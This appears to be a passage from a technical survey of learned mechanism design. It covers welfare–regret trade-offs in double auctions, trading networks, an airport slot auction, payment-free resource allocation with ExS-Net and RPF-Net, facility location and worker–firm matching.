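If the loss subtracts λ times the total regret from welfare, splitting the difference scores 1/6 − λ/18. The truthful rule scores 9/64, so splitting the difference scores higher if λ is below 0.469. If the loss uses expected ex post regret, as RegretNet does, each trader's regret is 1/12, because a trader who knows the other's report can move the price all the way to it. Splitting the difference then beats the posted price only if λ is below 1/4.

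In 1983, Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson worked out how strategic traders would play this game. In their linear equilibrium, Ana reports 2v/3 + 1/12 and Ben reports 2c/3 + 1/4. Her report is at least as high as his exactly when v − c is at least 1/4, so they make the same trades as under the best truthful rule. Welfare is 9/64, and the extra 5/192 that the loss counted disappears. Other equilibria are worse. For example, if Ana always reports 0 and Ben always reports 1, neither can gain by changing only their own report, and they never trade.

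By the revelation principle, a truthful rule can reproduce any equilibrium of a voluntary, self-financing mechanism. No such truthful rule gives welfare above 9/64, so no equilibrium of any voluntary, self-financing mechanism does either. Welfare can exceed that level only if traders report honestly even when they would gain by lying.

### The welfare-regret frontier

One simple family of rules between these two keeps the halfway price but allows a trade only if Ana's report exceeds Ben's by at least t. The table gives results for this family and the best truthful rule. Regret is interim and summed over both traders. The fourth column gives the weight λ at which each rule has the highest score among the whole family and the truthful rule.

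| Rule | Welfare if traders are honest | Total regret | Weight that selects it | Welfare in the linear equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap 0 (splitting the difference) | 0.1667 | 0.0556 | 0 | 0.1406 |
| Gap 0.05 | 0.1655 | 0.0405 | 0.18 | 0.1406 |
| Gap 0.10 | 0.1620 | 0.0285 | 0.43 | 0.1406 |
| Gap 0.15 | 0.1565 | 0.0193 | 0.81 | 0.1406 |
| Gap 0.20 | 0.1493 | 0.0127 | None | 0.1406 |
| Best truthful rule | 0.1406 | 0 | Above about 0.82 | 0.1406 |

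Small departures from full efficiency reduce welfare only slightly. A gap of 0.05 reduces it by 0.7% and removes 27% of the regret. When these rules are available, the truthful rule wins only at a weight of about 0.82 or more, compared with 0.469 without them.

The last column is the same in every row because strategic traders adjust their reports to offset the minimum gap. If Ana adds t/2 to her report and Ben subtracts t/2 from his, the rule with a gap of t produces the same trades and prices as splitting the difference would with their original reports.

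The welfare-regret frontier gives the highest welfare attainable at each permitted level of regret, among all rules that satisfy IR and budget balance. It is concave because a designer can randomize between two rules. Suppose the designer flips a coin after the traders report to choose between splitting the difference and the best truthful rule. If the traders are honest, welfare is the average of the two rules' welfare, 0.1536. Ana must choose a single report before the coin lands, so the most she can gain by lying is at most the average of her largest gains under the two rules. Regret is therefore convex under mixing, and total regret here is at most 0.0278. It is about 0.017, because a lie that helps under one rule hurts under the other.

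Maximising welfare minus λ times regret selects the point on such a curve where the slope is λ, meaning that another unit of regret adds only λ units of welfare. The toy seller in the section on training had a straight frontier with a slope of 1, so its best choice jumped from one extreme to the other as the weight λ passed 1. Papers that average regret over n agents instead of summing it need a weight n times as large for the same effect.

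A fixed weight sets the exchange rate between welfare and regret, and the resulting level of regret depends on the market. A regret limit, like RegretFormer's budget, sets the regret instead, and the exchange rate, which then depends on the market, can be read from the final multiplier if training converges. For example, if the designer limits total regret to 0.0285 in the family above, the multiplier should settle near 0.43.

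Weighting regret and limiting it stop being equivalent when the curve of welfare against regret for the available rules is not concave. In the table, no weight selects the gap of 0.20. Smaller gaps are better at weights below about 0.82, and the truthful rule is better at higher weights. A limit of 0.013 on total regret would select the gap of 0.20, because the smaller gaps exceed the limit and the truthful rule has lower welfare. A random mixture of the truthful rule and the gap of 0.15 would give higher welfare, about 0.151, for the same regret, if the designer can produce that mixture.

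A neural network of fixed size may not be able to represent the average of two rules that it can represent separately. Averaging the outputs of two networks generally requires a larger network, and averaging their parameters gives a different rule. The frontier between welfare and the gains from misreporting or refusing to take part may therefore have a dent, which training with fixed penalty weights can miss. Using a Lagrange multiplier alone doesn't solve the problem, because at each moment the multiplier is just another weight, and training may swing between the two sides of the dent. The squared term in an augmented Lagrangian can hold training at a point inside the dent if its coefficient ρ is large enough. Gradient descent may also stop at a poor rule that no small change improves. If the search for profitable misreports understates regret, a network can appear to lie beyond the frontier.

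### Learned double auctions

*Neural Double Auction Mechanism* (Suehara, Takeuchi and colleagues, 2024) adapts RegretNet to double auctions, which have several buyers and several sellers. Each seller offers one unit and each buyer wants one. The resulting mechanism, DoubleRegretNet, has a matching network that outputs the probability of trade for every buyer and seller, a payment network for buyers and a revenue network for sellers. Buyers pay a fraction of their reported expected value. Sellers receive their reported expected cost divided by a fraction, so they never receive less than that cost. Ex post IR is therefore built in. Training maximizes welfare, with a separate multiplier and squared penalty for each trader's regret and for the auctioneer's average deficit.

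Suehara and colleagues compared the result with VCG and with Preston McAfee's 1992 double auction, which is truthful and never runs a deficit but sometimes cancels the least valuable trade. All values and costs are uniform between 0 and 1. The last column is a benchmark, calculated in the same way as the 9/64 rule, that gives the loss from the best rule satisfying Bayesian IC, interim IR and budget balance on average. That rule matches the highest value with the lowest cost, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on, and lets a pair trade only if the gap between its value and cost is large enough.

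| Buyers and sellers | VCG welfare | VCG deficit | McAfee welfare | Learned welfare | Learned regret per trader | Learned loss | Loss from best Bayesian rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0.437 | 0.220 | 0.376 | 0.413 | 0.005 | 5.5% | 5.6% |
| 3 and 3 | 0.703 | 0.236 | 0.640 | 0.683 | 0.005 | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| 5 and 5 | 1.135 | 0.227 | 1.074 | 1.123 | 0.010 | 1.1% | 1.0% |

The learned auction loses much less welfare than McAfee's, which loses 14%, 9% and 5%, and its average deficit is at most 0.00015. Its losses almost match those of the best Bayesian rule, so a truthful mechanism could in principle reach the same welfare. The match is less exact than it looks for the two smaller markets, which Suehara and colleagues tested on a grid of values in steps of 0.1. The grid gives more weight to extreme values than the uniform distribution does, which raises efficient welfare from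 0.400 and 0.643 to 0.437 and 0.703.

Regret is small per trader, but with five buyers and five sellers it adds up to about 0.10, twice the learned auction's welfare advantage over McAfee's. A designer who counts a unit of regret as more than about half a unit of welfare should therefore prefer McAfee's auction in this market. With two buyers and two sellers, total regret is 0.02 and the welfare advantage is 0.037, so the learned auction is preferable until a unit of regret counts for almost two units of welfare. Regret per trader also doubled in the largest market, although a single trader usually has less influence on prices when there are more competitors. This suggests that training, not the market itself, limited the result.

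Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Deep Learning for Double Auction*, trained a double auction to maximise the platform's profit instead. They report no welfare figures, but the one-buyer, one-seller case shows how much welfare can be lost under this objective. A trade with a gap of d earns the platform 2d − 1 on average, so a profit-maximising platform allows only trades with gaps of at least 0.5. It earns 1/24, and welfare falls to 1/12, half the maximum.

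The network caps each buyer's payment at the reported value of what the buyer gets and raises each seller's revenue to at least the reported cost, which builds in individual rationality (IR). Training penalizes violations of Bayesian incentive compatibility (IC). For buyers and sellers separately, a search looks for the trader, true value and false report that give the largest gain from misreporting. This gives only two penalties, however many traders there are.

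The training step also changes how profit and truthfulness compete. Let g₀ be the gradient of the profit loss and g₁ the gradient of a penalty. If they point in conflicting directions, meaning that their inner product is negative, Liu and Zhang replace g₀ with

g₀ − (g₀ · g₁ / |g₁|²) × g₁.

This removes the part of the profit step that would increase the violation. For example, if g₀ is (−2, 1) and g₁ is (1, 0), the new g₀ is (0, 1). A small profit step then leaves the violation unchanged, so the designer no longer sets an exchange rate between profit and violation to choose a point on the frontier.

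With ten buyers and eight sellers, the new network achieved social welfare of 9.95, and its largest violations were 0.005 for buyers and 0.0048 for sellers. A standard network with a Lagrangian loss achieved 5.36, with violations of 0.24 and 0.10. Removing the gradient correction lowered the new network's welfare to 9.73 and made its violations about ten times as large. With twenty traders on each side, the correction made almost no difference.

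These violations may be underestimated. The misreport search takes 20 steps with a learning rate of 0.001, so if the slope is around 1, a report moves by only 0.02, while the range of possible values is 0.9 wide. A trader whose best lie is further from the true value would appear to gain little by lying.

### Trading networks

Osogami and colleagues kept efficiency and truthfulness exact and relaxed the other two conditions. They study networks of firms that trade through two-party contracts, such as supply chains, and add an independent party that can collect and pay out money. Their mechanism picks the set of trades with the highest total reported value and uses Groves payments. Firm i pays hᵢ, which depends only on the others' reports, minus the total value the others get from the chosen trades.

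As in the auctions of Tacchetti and colleagues, honesty is a dominant strategy whatever hᵢ is, and the mechanism loses no welfare if every firm takes part. Interim IR and ex ante budget balance constrain hᵢ. If every firm has finitely many types, finding the functions hᵢ is a linear program. With n firms and m types each, it has n × mⁿ⁻¹ unknowns and n × m + 1 constraints, so five firms with ten types each give 50,000 unknowns.

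In the earlier example with two values and two costs, efficient trade creates 0.45 on average. To balance the budget, the averages of h for Ana and Ben must add up to at least 0.45. If their types are independent, IR limits each average to what the mechanism creates when that trader has the less favourable type, which is 0.2. The total is at most 0.4, so no choice of h meets both requirements. The same happens with any numbers for which trade is inefficient only between the two less favourable types. The efficient rule described earlier, which leaves 0.15 on average, avoids this problem because its payments don't have the Groves form.

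The result changes if the types are correlated, so that Ben has a low cost 60% of the time when Ana's value is high and a high cost 60% of the time when her value is low. Then h can be 0.58 when the other trader has the favourable type and −0.12 otherwise. The budget now balances on average, and both traders at least break even on average whatever their type. But if Ana's value is 0.4 and Ben's cost is 0, she pays 0.58 and loses 0.18. She accepts this risk because, when her value is low, Ben is more likely to have a high cost, in which case she receives 0.12 without trading.

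Weaker correlation requires more extreme charges. If the 60% falls to 51%, the charge h must be about 1.70 in one case and −1.25 in the other, even though the painting is worth at most 1. Real firms might refuse such a contract even if it breaks even on average.

For larger problems, Osogami and colleagues replace each hᵢ with a machine-learning model and train it on sampled types using an augmented Lagrangian. Checking interim IR requires each firm's average welfare for each of its types, but a sample may contain a given type only once. They therefore fit a separate regression model to estimate these averages and use cautious confidence bounds for both constraints.

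They also use two hand-designed versions of hᵢ to reduce the number of inputs. The first uses the highest total value that the other firms could get from any set of trades, which rules out deficits. The second considers only trades that don't involve firm i, which ensures that no firm loses by taking part, as long as no firm's presence lowers total welfare. If Ana's value is 0.8 and Ben's cost is 0.5, the first version makes Ana pay 0.5 and gives Ben nothing for his painting. The second version, which is VCG, gives Ben 0.8. A model that takes the inputs of both versions can learn a compromise.

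In experiments with one seller and one buyer, each with two types, Osogami and colleagues report that the method found mechanisms with all four properties in the relaxed sense, in cases where no mechanism can have all four in the strict sense. By the argument above, the types in such cases must be correlated.

### Revenue, welfare and fairness in an airport auction

In October 2026, *Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design* traced the trade-off between the seller's revenue and social welfare in an auction of airport slots. Four simulated airlines, JetBlue, Frontier, Spirit and Sun Country, bid for four slots at Washington National Airport, and each can win any pair of slots or all four. Each airline values a bundle at the highest operating profit it could make from those slots, estimated from real fares, routes and seat numbers. The data consist of 80,000 training profiles and 20,000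 test profiles.

Feasibility and individual rationality are built in, and regret is penalized with an adjustable weight that stays between 0.1 and 5. The objective is s × revenue + (1 − s) × welfare, where the designer chooses s, which is separate from the weight on regret. Welfare here includes the seller's revenue, so welfare minus revenue is what the airlines keep.

| Mechanism | Revenue ($1,000) | Welfare ($1,000) | Welfare lost compared with VCG | Kept by airlines ($1,000) |
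|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 139 | 819 | 0% | 680 |
| Equal-share lottery | 0 | 518 | 37% | 518 |
| Learned, s = 0 | 150 | 814 | 1% | 664 |
| Learned, s = 0.25 | 370 | 635 | 22% | 265 |
| Learned, s = 0.5 | 376 | 625 | 24% | 249 |
| Learned, s = 0.75 | 377 | 615 | 25% | 238 |
| Learned, s = 1 | 391 | 418 | 49% | 27 |

The auction that aims only for revenue (s = 1) creates less welfare than giving every airline an equal chance. Moving from s = 0.75 to s = 1 has by far the worst trade-off of any step towards revenue, since it raises revenue by $14,000 and lowers welfare by $197,000.

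The table also shows that training fell short of the frontier. For s = 0.25, the learned auction scores 0.25 × 370 + 0.75 × 635, or about 569, while VCG scores 649. VCG also has no regret, and the network was first trained to imitate it. Moving from the auction at s = 0 to the one at s = 0.25 gives up 81 cents of welfare for each dollar of revenue gained, which is worthwhile only if s is above about 0.45. The network was trained on rescaled values, so its training objective may differ from the objective in dollars. If the two are the same, training settled on a poor solution.

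Measured regret is very low, averaging at most about $20 for any auction in the table. This seems inconsistent with the airlines paying 94% of their value at s = 1, because bidders who pay nearly everything they report can usually gain by reporting less. One possible explanation is that the gradient search missed profitable misreports, and the paper treats its regret figures as lower bounds.

Another possible explanation is that the airlines' values are correlated. As the paper describes the data, a single set of random time-of-day multipliers applies to all four airlines in a profile, so one airline's reports reveal a lot about the others' values. An auction can then use the rivals' reports alone to set a high price for an airline, as in the two-bidder example from Sun and colleagues, where the values always add up to 1. But if this is the explanation, a truthful auction could keep VCG's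 allocation and collect almost all of the $819,000. The learned curve would be far inside the true frontier, and most of the welfare loss in the table would be avoidable.

The paper also adds a penalty for missing a target level of fairness, which it measures with the Jain index:

J = (Σᵢ uᵢ)² / (n × Σᵢ uᵢ²).

The index is 1 if all n airlines have equal utility and 1/n, here 0.25, if one airline gets everything. With welfare as the objective, raising the target index from 0.25 to 0.5 reduced welfare by 4%, and raising it to 0.875 reduced welfare by 15%. The achieved values were 0.48 and 0.86.

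With revenue as the objective, the same increase in the target reduced revenue by only 4%. But the index doesn't depend on the scale of the utilities, so it can be high even when every airline keeps almost nothing. At a target of 0.5, the auction collected $382,777 of a total value of $382,784, leaving about $7 for the four airlines together. Welfare in these auctions was about half of VCG's at every target.

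## Allocation without payments: trading welfare against truthfulness

Some allocations can't involve payments. Patients don't bid for donor organs, charities don't auction food, and firms rarely charge their own teams for GPU hours. A designer can still penalise regret, but loses the easiest way to make honesty worthwhile. In VCG, for example, only the payment stops a losing bidder from claiming a high value.

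Suppose Ana and Ben both want the painting and nobody may pay. Ana wants the highest possible chance of getting it, whatever it is worth to her. If her chance depended on her report, she would always submit whichever report gave her the best chance, so under a truthful rule her report can't affect her chance, and Ben's can't affect his. If one of them always gets the painting, Ana's chance is 1 minus Ben's, so Ben's report can't affect hers either. The best truthful rule for unknown values is therefore a fixed lottery. If Ana's value is 0.8 and Ben's is 0.5, a fair coin gives an average welfare of 0.65, compared with 0.8 under VCG.

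With two goods, a truthful rule can use some information about agents' relative values. Suppose Ana and Ben run research teams that share a firm's GPU time and memory. Ana can't credibly say that she wants everything more than Ben does, but she may be willing to give up memory to get GPU time. Guo and Conitzer (2010), in *Strategy-proof Allocation of Multiple Items between Two Agents without Payments or Priors*, point out that only these relative values matter without money, because doubling all of Ana's values wouldn't change her behaviour under any rule. They therefore scale each agent's values to add up to 1, so that total welfare doesn't depend on who uses bigger numbers.

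Even when each agent's values are scaled to sum to 1, the welfare-maximising rule can reward misreporting. It gives each good to the agent who reports the higher value for it. Suppose Ana values GPU time at 0.6 and memory at 0.4, while Ben values them at 0.55 and 0.45. If both report truthfully, Ana gets the GPU time and Ben gets the memory, worth 0.45 to him. If Ben instead reports 0.7 and 0.3, he gets the GPU time, worth 0.55 to him, and total welfare falls from 1.05 to 0.95.

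### How much welfare a truthful rule can guarantee

Guo and Conitzer measured a rule by its worst case, the smallest fraction of the maximum total welfare it achieves across all pairs of types. Splitting everything evenly guarantees only half. If Ana wants only GPU time and Ben wants only memory, the maximum is 2 and an even split gives 1.

To find a limit for all truthful rules, they restricted each agent to 51 possible types and used a linear program to choose the shares for every pair of types. The best guarantee it found was 0.841. A guarantee for all types must also hold for these 51, so no truthful rule in their model can guarantee more. They also found a truthful rule that guarantees 0.828. A coin flip picks one agent to shop with one unit of artificial currency, and the other agent gets what is left. The price of each good rises as the shopper spends more on it, which encourages shoppers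 to concentrate on what they value. Neither agent gains by lying, because the shopper does best by reporting truthfully and the other agent's report doesn't affect the allocation. With very many goods, however, no rule of this kind can guarantee more than half.

Guo and Conitzer state their bound for every strategy-proof mechanism, but their model requires the mechanism to hand out everything. *Better Strategyproof Mechanisms without Payments or Prior* (Cheung, 2016) lowers the limit to less than a billionth above 5/6 (about 0.833) by solving the same program on a finer grid of 401 types. Cheung also found a rule that reaches 5/6. If Ana values both goods equally and Ben wants only memory, that rule gives Ana about 85% of the GPU time and 35% of the memory. Ben gets the remaining 15% of the GPU time, which he can't use, and total welfare is 1.25 instead of 1.5.

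A rule that may discard some of the goods can do better. Cheung constructed one that guarantees 0.8336, only slightly above 5/6, and showed that none can guarantee more than 0.8644.

### Proportional fairness and a profitable lie

Maximising total welfare can leave someone with almost nothing. Nash welfare is the product of the agents' utilities, so it is zero if anyone gets nothing. The agents' values also don't need to be put on a common scale, because doubling Ana's values doubles the product for every allocation and leaves the best one unchanged. The allocation that maximises Nash welfare is called proportionally fair. Switching from it to any other allocation changes the agents' utilities by percentages that add up to zero or less. Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, report that with two agents the proportionally fair allocation always reaches at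 least 93.3% of the maximum total welfare, for a class of valuations that includes the ones used here.

Proportional fairness is not truthful. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Payment-Free Resource Allocation Mechanisms*, give an example in which one agent can raise its utility by up to 17%. Suppose there is one unit of GPU time and one of memory. Ana values them at 1 and 0.5, and Ben values them at 1 and 0.25. Memory matters relatively more to Ana, so she gets all of it, plus some share s of the GPU time. The product is

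(s + 0.5) × (1 − s),

which is largest at s = 0.25. Both agents then have a utility of 0.75.

If Ana claims that memory is worth only r to her, the rule maximises (s + r) × (1 − s) instead, which gives s = (1 − r)/2. The less she claims to value memory, the more GPU time she gets in compensation, and she still gets all the memory as long as r is above Ben's 0.25. If she claims just over 0.25, she gets about 0.375 of the GPU time and her true utility is about 0.875, a gain of about 0.125, or 17%. Ben's utility falls to about 0.625.

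If Ana reports slightly less than 0.25, the rule gives the memory to Ben. She then gets only 0.625 of the GPU time, which is worse for her than telling the truth. She therefore needs to know Ben's values to choose the best lie. Ben cannot gain by lying in this example.

### Throwing resources away as a form of payment

Cole and colleagues removed the incentive to lie with a rule called Partial Allocation. It computes the proportionally fair allocation and then gives each agent only a fraction of its bundle. With equally weighted agents, agent i's fraction is

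fᵢ = (the product of the others' utilities with i present) / (the product of the others' utilities if i were absent).

Without Ana, Ben would get everything, for a utility of 1.25. With her he has 0.75, so she keeps 0.75/1.25 = 60% of her bundle, worth 0.45. Ben keeps 0.75/1.5 = 50% of his, worth 0.375. The mechanism discards the rest. If Ana tells her best lie from before, her bundle is worth 0.875, but Ben's utility drops to 0.625 and she keeps half, which leaves her with 0.4375 instead of 0.45.

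The proof that this always works resembles the one for VCG. Agent i ends up with its own utility times the product of the others' utilities, divided by a number that its report doesn't affect. Proportional fairness maximises that product for the reported values, so an honest report gets agent i the best result. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the discarded share then corresponds to the VCG payment. Unlike a VCG payment, which someone receives, the discarded GPU time is wasted.

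The waste can be large. In the example, the mechanism hands out 52.5% of the GPU time and 60% of the memory, and Nash welfare falls from 0.5625 to 0.169. Splitting both goods in half is also truthful and would give Ana 0.75 and Ben 0.625. Partial Allocation is more useful when agents want different things. If Ana wants only GPU time and Ben only memory, they don't compete and the mechanism discards nothing. Cheung describes a truthful two-agent version that picks either Partial Allocation or the even split, whichever has the higher total welfare, and guarantees two-thirds of the maximum for any number of goods. By averaging it with other versions, he raised the guarantee to 0.678.

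Partial Allocation also has a guarantee for every individual. With n equally weighted agents, each gets at least

(1 + 1/(n − 1))^−(n − 1)

of its proportionally fair utility. When agent i leaves, it loses 100% of its utility, so the percentage gains of the others can add up to at most 100%. The product of their utilities grows most if they share that gain equally, which gives the formula. The guarantee is 1/2 for two agents, 0.39 for ten, and never falls below 1/e, or about 0.368.

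With n agents, no truthful rule can guarantee every agent more than (n + 1)/2n of its proportionally fair utility. This bound is 3/4 for two agents and approaches 1/2 as n grows. For two agents, the argument uses 2k + 2 goods, where k is large. Ben values one good 2k + 1 times as much as each of the others. If Ana values all goods equally, the proportionally fair allocation gives her everything except Ben's favourite. A rule that guarantees every agent a fraction ρ of this utility must therefore give her roughly a fraction ρ of those goods.

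Now suppose Ana values one of them as much as Ben values his. If she pretends to be indifferent, she gets ρ of her favourite and about ρ of the others, worth about 4kρ in total. A truthful rule must give her at least that much when she reports honestly, and the same holds for Ben. But the proportionally fair allocation gives each of them only about 3k, and no allocation gives both of them more, so ρ can't exceed 3/4.

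The losses can be much smaller when many people compete for each item. Cole and colleagues had in mind the Czech privatisation of the early 1990s, in which citizens used vouchers to bid for shares in 1,491 firms. For such cases, they designed a second truthful mechanism based on the prices that would balance supply and demand if each agent had one unit of play money. It guarantees each agent a fraction of the fair value equal to the smallest ratio, over all items, of an item's price to that price rounded up to a whole number. If every price is at least 10, each agent gets at least 10/11, or about 91%, of the fair value.

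### ExS-Net: an artificial agent that receives the waste

Proportional fairness has the highest Nash welfare, and Partial Allocation has no regret. Zeng and colleagues trained networks to find rules between the two. Each agent reports a value for every resource and a demand, the amount beyond which more is useless to it. The designer then solves

maximise E[Σ over i of log uᵢ], subject to E[explᵢ] ≤ ε for every agent i,

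where uᵢ is agent i's utility and explᵢ is its exploitability, another name for ex post regret. Agents can misreport their values, their demands or both. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so that a 1% loss costs the same whichever agent suffers it. No participation penalty is necessary, since an agent that receives some resources for free can't be worse off than one that receives none.

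Training alternates between two updates. The first moves the network's parameters to lower

Σ over i of γᵢ × explᵢ − Σ over i of log uᵢ,

and the second adjusts each agent's multiplier:

γᵢ ← max(0, γᵢ + β × (explᵢ − ε)),

where β is a step size. This is the method that RegretFormer uses for its regret budget, except that the budget here is an absolute amount per agent instead of a share of revenue. There is no squared penalty.

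A network that always hands out everything can do little to discourage misreporting, so the first architecture, ExS-Net, adds a synthetic agent that works like RegretNet's dummy bidder. The synthetic agent receives a softmax share of each resource, and the mechanism discards that share. If Ana and Ben each score 2 for a resource and the synthetic agent scores 0, Ana and Ben get 47% each and the remaining 6% is discarded. ExS-Net also discards anything it assigns to an agent beyond that agent's demand, instead of giving it to someone else. Zeng and colleagues found that ExS-Net learned to withhold very little.

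### RPF-Net: steering away from what a liar would want

*Regularized Proportional Fairness Mechanism for Resource Allocation Without Money* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) introduced RPF-Net, which starts from the proportionally fair allocation and learns only a correction to it, whereas ExS-Net learns the whole allocation.

Let yᵢ be the bundle that agent i would get from its best lie. One way to discourage the lie is to require that agent i's bundle aᵢ not resemble yᵢ too closely, by limiting the inner product of the two. In the optimisation problem, this limit becomes a linear penalty, some weight times ⟨aᵢ, yᵢ⟩. Unfortunately, yᵢ depends on the mechanism, which in turn depends on yᵢ. RPF-Net avoids this circle by letting a neural network output a vector zᵢ in place of the weight times yᵢ. For each set of reports, the mechanism then solves

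minimise −Σ over i of log(aᵢ · vᵢ) + Σ over i of ⟨aᵢ, zᵢ⟩

over all allocations that respect the agents' demands and the available amounts. If the network outputs zeros, the result is proportional fairness. If it outputs large positive numbers, the mechanism leaves some resources unused.

In the earlier example, Ana's best lie is to report a memory value just above 0.25, which raises her share of the GPU time from 0.25 to 0.375. If the network sets z = 2/3 on her GPU time for that report, her share goes back to 0.25 and she gains nothing by lying. No resources go to waste, but if her memory value really is 0.25, Ana now gets a utility of 0.5 instead of 0.625. She would do better to report slightly less than 0.25, give up the memory and get 0.625. The network therefore has to find corrections that work together across all reports.

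Training adjusts z only through the constrained objective, so z need not equal the liar's bundle. The derivation therefore explains the form of the correction but not what the network ends up computing. Zeng and colleagues train through the optimisation step by differentiating the conditions that the best allocation must satisfy. This gives a system of 3NM + M linear equations for N agents and M resources, or 93 equations for ten agents and three resources. The same technique let them search for the misreports that benefit an agent most under proportional fairness itself, which nobody had done systematically before.

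### What the networks achieved

In the experiments, values were drawn uniformly between 0.1 and 1. Each agent wanted each resource with probability 1/2, in an amount also uniform between 0.1 and 1. The amount available was half a unit per agent. The table gives the results for two agents and two resources. The coin flip chooses between proportional fairness and Partial Allocation with equal probability. The last column is the share of the available resources that the mechanism allocated.

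| Mechanism | Nash welfare | Exploitability | Resources handed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional fairness | 0.0800 | 0.00370 | 56.6% |
| Partial Allocation | 0.0222 | 0 | 26.2% |
| Coin flip | 0.0511 | 0.00185 | 41.4% |
| ExS-Net | 0.0724 | 0.00040 | 55.0% |
| RPF-Net | 0.0797 | 0.00040 | 56.5% |

Both networks cut exploitability by 89% compared with proportional fairness. RPF-Net lost almost no Nash welfare, while ExS-Net lost about 10%. Zeng and colleagues also trained ExS-Net with a range of weights on exploitability, and the resulting trade-offs between welfare and exploitability were much better than those from choosing between mechanisms at random.

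With ten agents and three resources, both networks again cut exploitability by more than 80%. An ordinary softmax network without a synthetic agent did well with two agents but achieved almost no Nash welfare with ten. Because Nash welfare multiplies the agents' utilities, small individual losses greatly reduce it in large groups. If each of 40 agents gets 82% of its fair utility, the product falls to 0.04% of its maximum. For 40 agents with three resources and 60 agents with two, the ExS-Net paper therefore reports average utility, which stayed above 82% of the proportionally fair level while exploitability fell by 88% to 96%.

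RPF-Net's better allocations take much more computing. The times below are for ten agents and three resources, as multiples of ExS-Net's.

| Mechanism | Training time | Time to compute an allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional fairness | None | 40 |
| Partial Allocation | None | 310 |
| ExS-Net | 1 | 1 |
| RPF-Net | 380 | 115 |

The size of the improvement over the truthful alternatives is open to doubt. With two equal agents, Partial Allocation never discards more than half of anyone's bundle. If proportional fairness hands out 56.6% of the resources, Partial Allocation should hand out at least 28.3% on the same test cases, but the table has 26.2%. The gap between the two should also be much smaller, because with the demands and amounts described, both agents can have everything they want in about 72% of cases, and Partial Allocation then discards nothing. Either the test data or the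 Partial Allocation baseline seems to differ from the description.

The comparison also leaves out a simple truthful rule, which ignores the agents' values and shares out each resource separately. If there is enough of a resource, both agents get what they ask for. If not, they split it equally, unless one asks for less than half, in which case it gets all it asks for and the other gets the rest. An agent never gains anything useful by asking for too much. On the data as described, this rule's Nash welfare would average about 0.066 with zero exploitability. It beats the coin flip on both measures, and its welfare is not far below ExS-Net's. The comparison is rough because the reported figures are noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.015 for proportional fairness.

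Scarcity becomes even rarer as the number of agents grows. With ten agents, total demand for a resource exceeds supply only about 2% of the time, and with 40 it almost never does. When supply is sufficient, proportional fairness gives everyone all they want, so nobody can gain from lying. If the large experiments used the same supply rule, ExS-Net gave up as much as 18% of utility to prevent gains that were already close to zero. The paper reports these results only relative to proportional fairness, so readers can't tell how large the original gains were. In a separate test with two agents, Zeng and colleagues varied the supply of each resource from 0.25 to 1.5 units. ExS-Net performed well throughout, which is better evidence that it works when resources are scarce.

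Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their gradient search may miss the best lie, and that training sometimes violates the constraint when ε is too small. They also prove a bound on exploitability when real agents differ from the training data.

### Locating facilities

When a town chooses where to build a school, neighbours may want the same site, whereas agents dividing goods always disagree because each wants more of everything. *Learning-Augmented Mechanism Design* (2022) defines each agent's cost as the distance from its preferred location to the facility, and the social cost as either the average or the largest of these distances.

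For one school on a straight road, choosing the median of the reported locations is truthful and minimises the average distance. If a family to the right of the median lies, it can only move the school left, away from itself. Minimising the largest distance is not truthful, because it puts the school halfway between the two outermost reported locations. If the outermost families are Ana at 0.8 and Ben at 0.5, the school goes to 0.65. By reporting 1, Ana can move it to 0.75, which is 0.1 closer to her.

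With two schools, minimizing even the average distance conflicts with truthfulness. Suppose three families live at 0, one at 0.4 and one at 1. The best sites are 0 and 1, and only the family at 0.4 has to travel. If that family reports 0.51, the plan with the shortest total distance groups it with the family at 1 and puts the second school somewhere between 0.51 and 1. If the rule breaks ties to the left, the school goes to 0.51. The family now travels 0.11 instead of 0.4, while the total distance rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Always building at the leftmost and rightmost reports is truthful but can make the total distance longer than necessary. With families at 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, the total distance is 1.5, although 0.5 is possible.

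A neural network can instead take the reported locations, output the sites, and learn to minimise the expected social cost under a limit on regret, which is now the distance an agent can save by lying. Golowich and colleagues introduced this approach in 2018. *Large Language Models for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design* (2025) describes their networks as approximately strategyproof and optimal in experiments, but criticises the need for domain knowledge and extensive tuning, and instead uses language models to design the mechanisms. *Search and Verification for Strategyproof Facility Location on Metric Graphs* (November 2026) studies the problem on metric graphs, where a location can be anywhere along a web of connected roads.

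### Matching workers with firms

In two-sided matching, such as between workers and firms, both sides have preferences. A matching is stable if nobody has a partner they would rather do without, and no worker and firm would both prefer each other to their current partners. The first condition is individual rationality, so stability requires voluntary participation. No mechanism is both always stable and truthful for everyone.

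The standard stable mechanism is deferred acceptance. Workers propose to firms in order of preference, and each firm keeps its best proposal so far and rejects the rest. The mechanism is truthful for the workers, who make the proposals, but not for the firms. Suppose Ana prefers firm F to firm G and Ben prefers G to F, while F prefers Ben and G prefers Ana. Ana proposes to F, Ben proposes to G, and each firm hires its second choice. But if F claims that it would rather hire nobody than Ana, she proposes to G, which drops Ben for her. Ben then proposes to F, so F gets its first choice.

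The truthful alternative, random serial dictatorship, puts all workers and firms in a random order and lets each unmatched agent in turn pick its favourite remaining partner. Nobody gains by lying about their favourite. But the chosen partner has no say, so the matching may be unstable and some agents may end up with partners they find unacceptable.

In *Deep Learning for Two-Sided Matching*, Ravindranath, Feng and colleagues (2021) trained a network to find mechanisms between these two. The network outputs the probability of each worker-firm match and sets it to zero whenever either side reports that the other is unacceptable. Truthful agents therefore never get an unacceptable partner, and training needs no participation penalty. This rule also gives agents an easy way to lie, as F did by crossing Ana off its list. A truthful mechanism must ensure that crossing off one partner doesn't raise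 the chance of getting a better one.

Because agents report only rankings, Ravindranath and colleagues needed a form of regret that doesn't depend on exact utilities. They compare a worker's chances of getting its top choice, one of its top two choices, and so on down to its last acceptable choice. If honesty makes each of these chances at least as high as any lie would, it is best for every set of utilities consistent with the ranking. Regret is the amount by which a lie breaks these inequalities. In the example, F's lie raises its chance of getting its top choice from 0 to 1.

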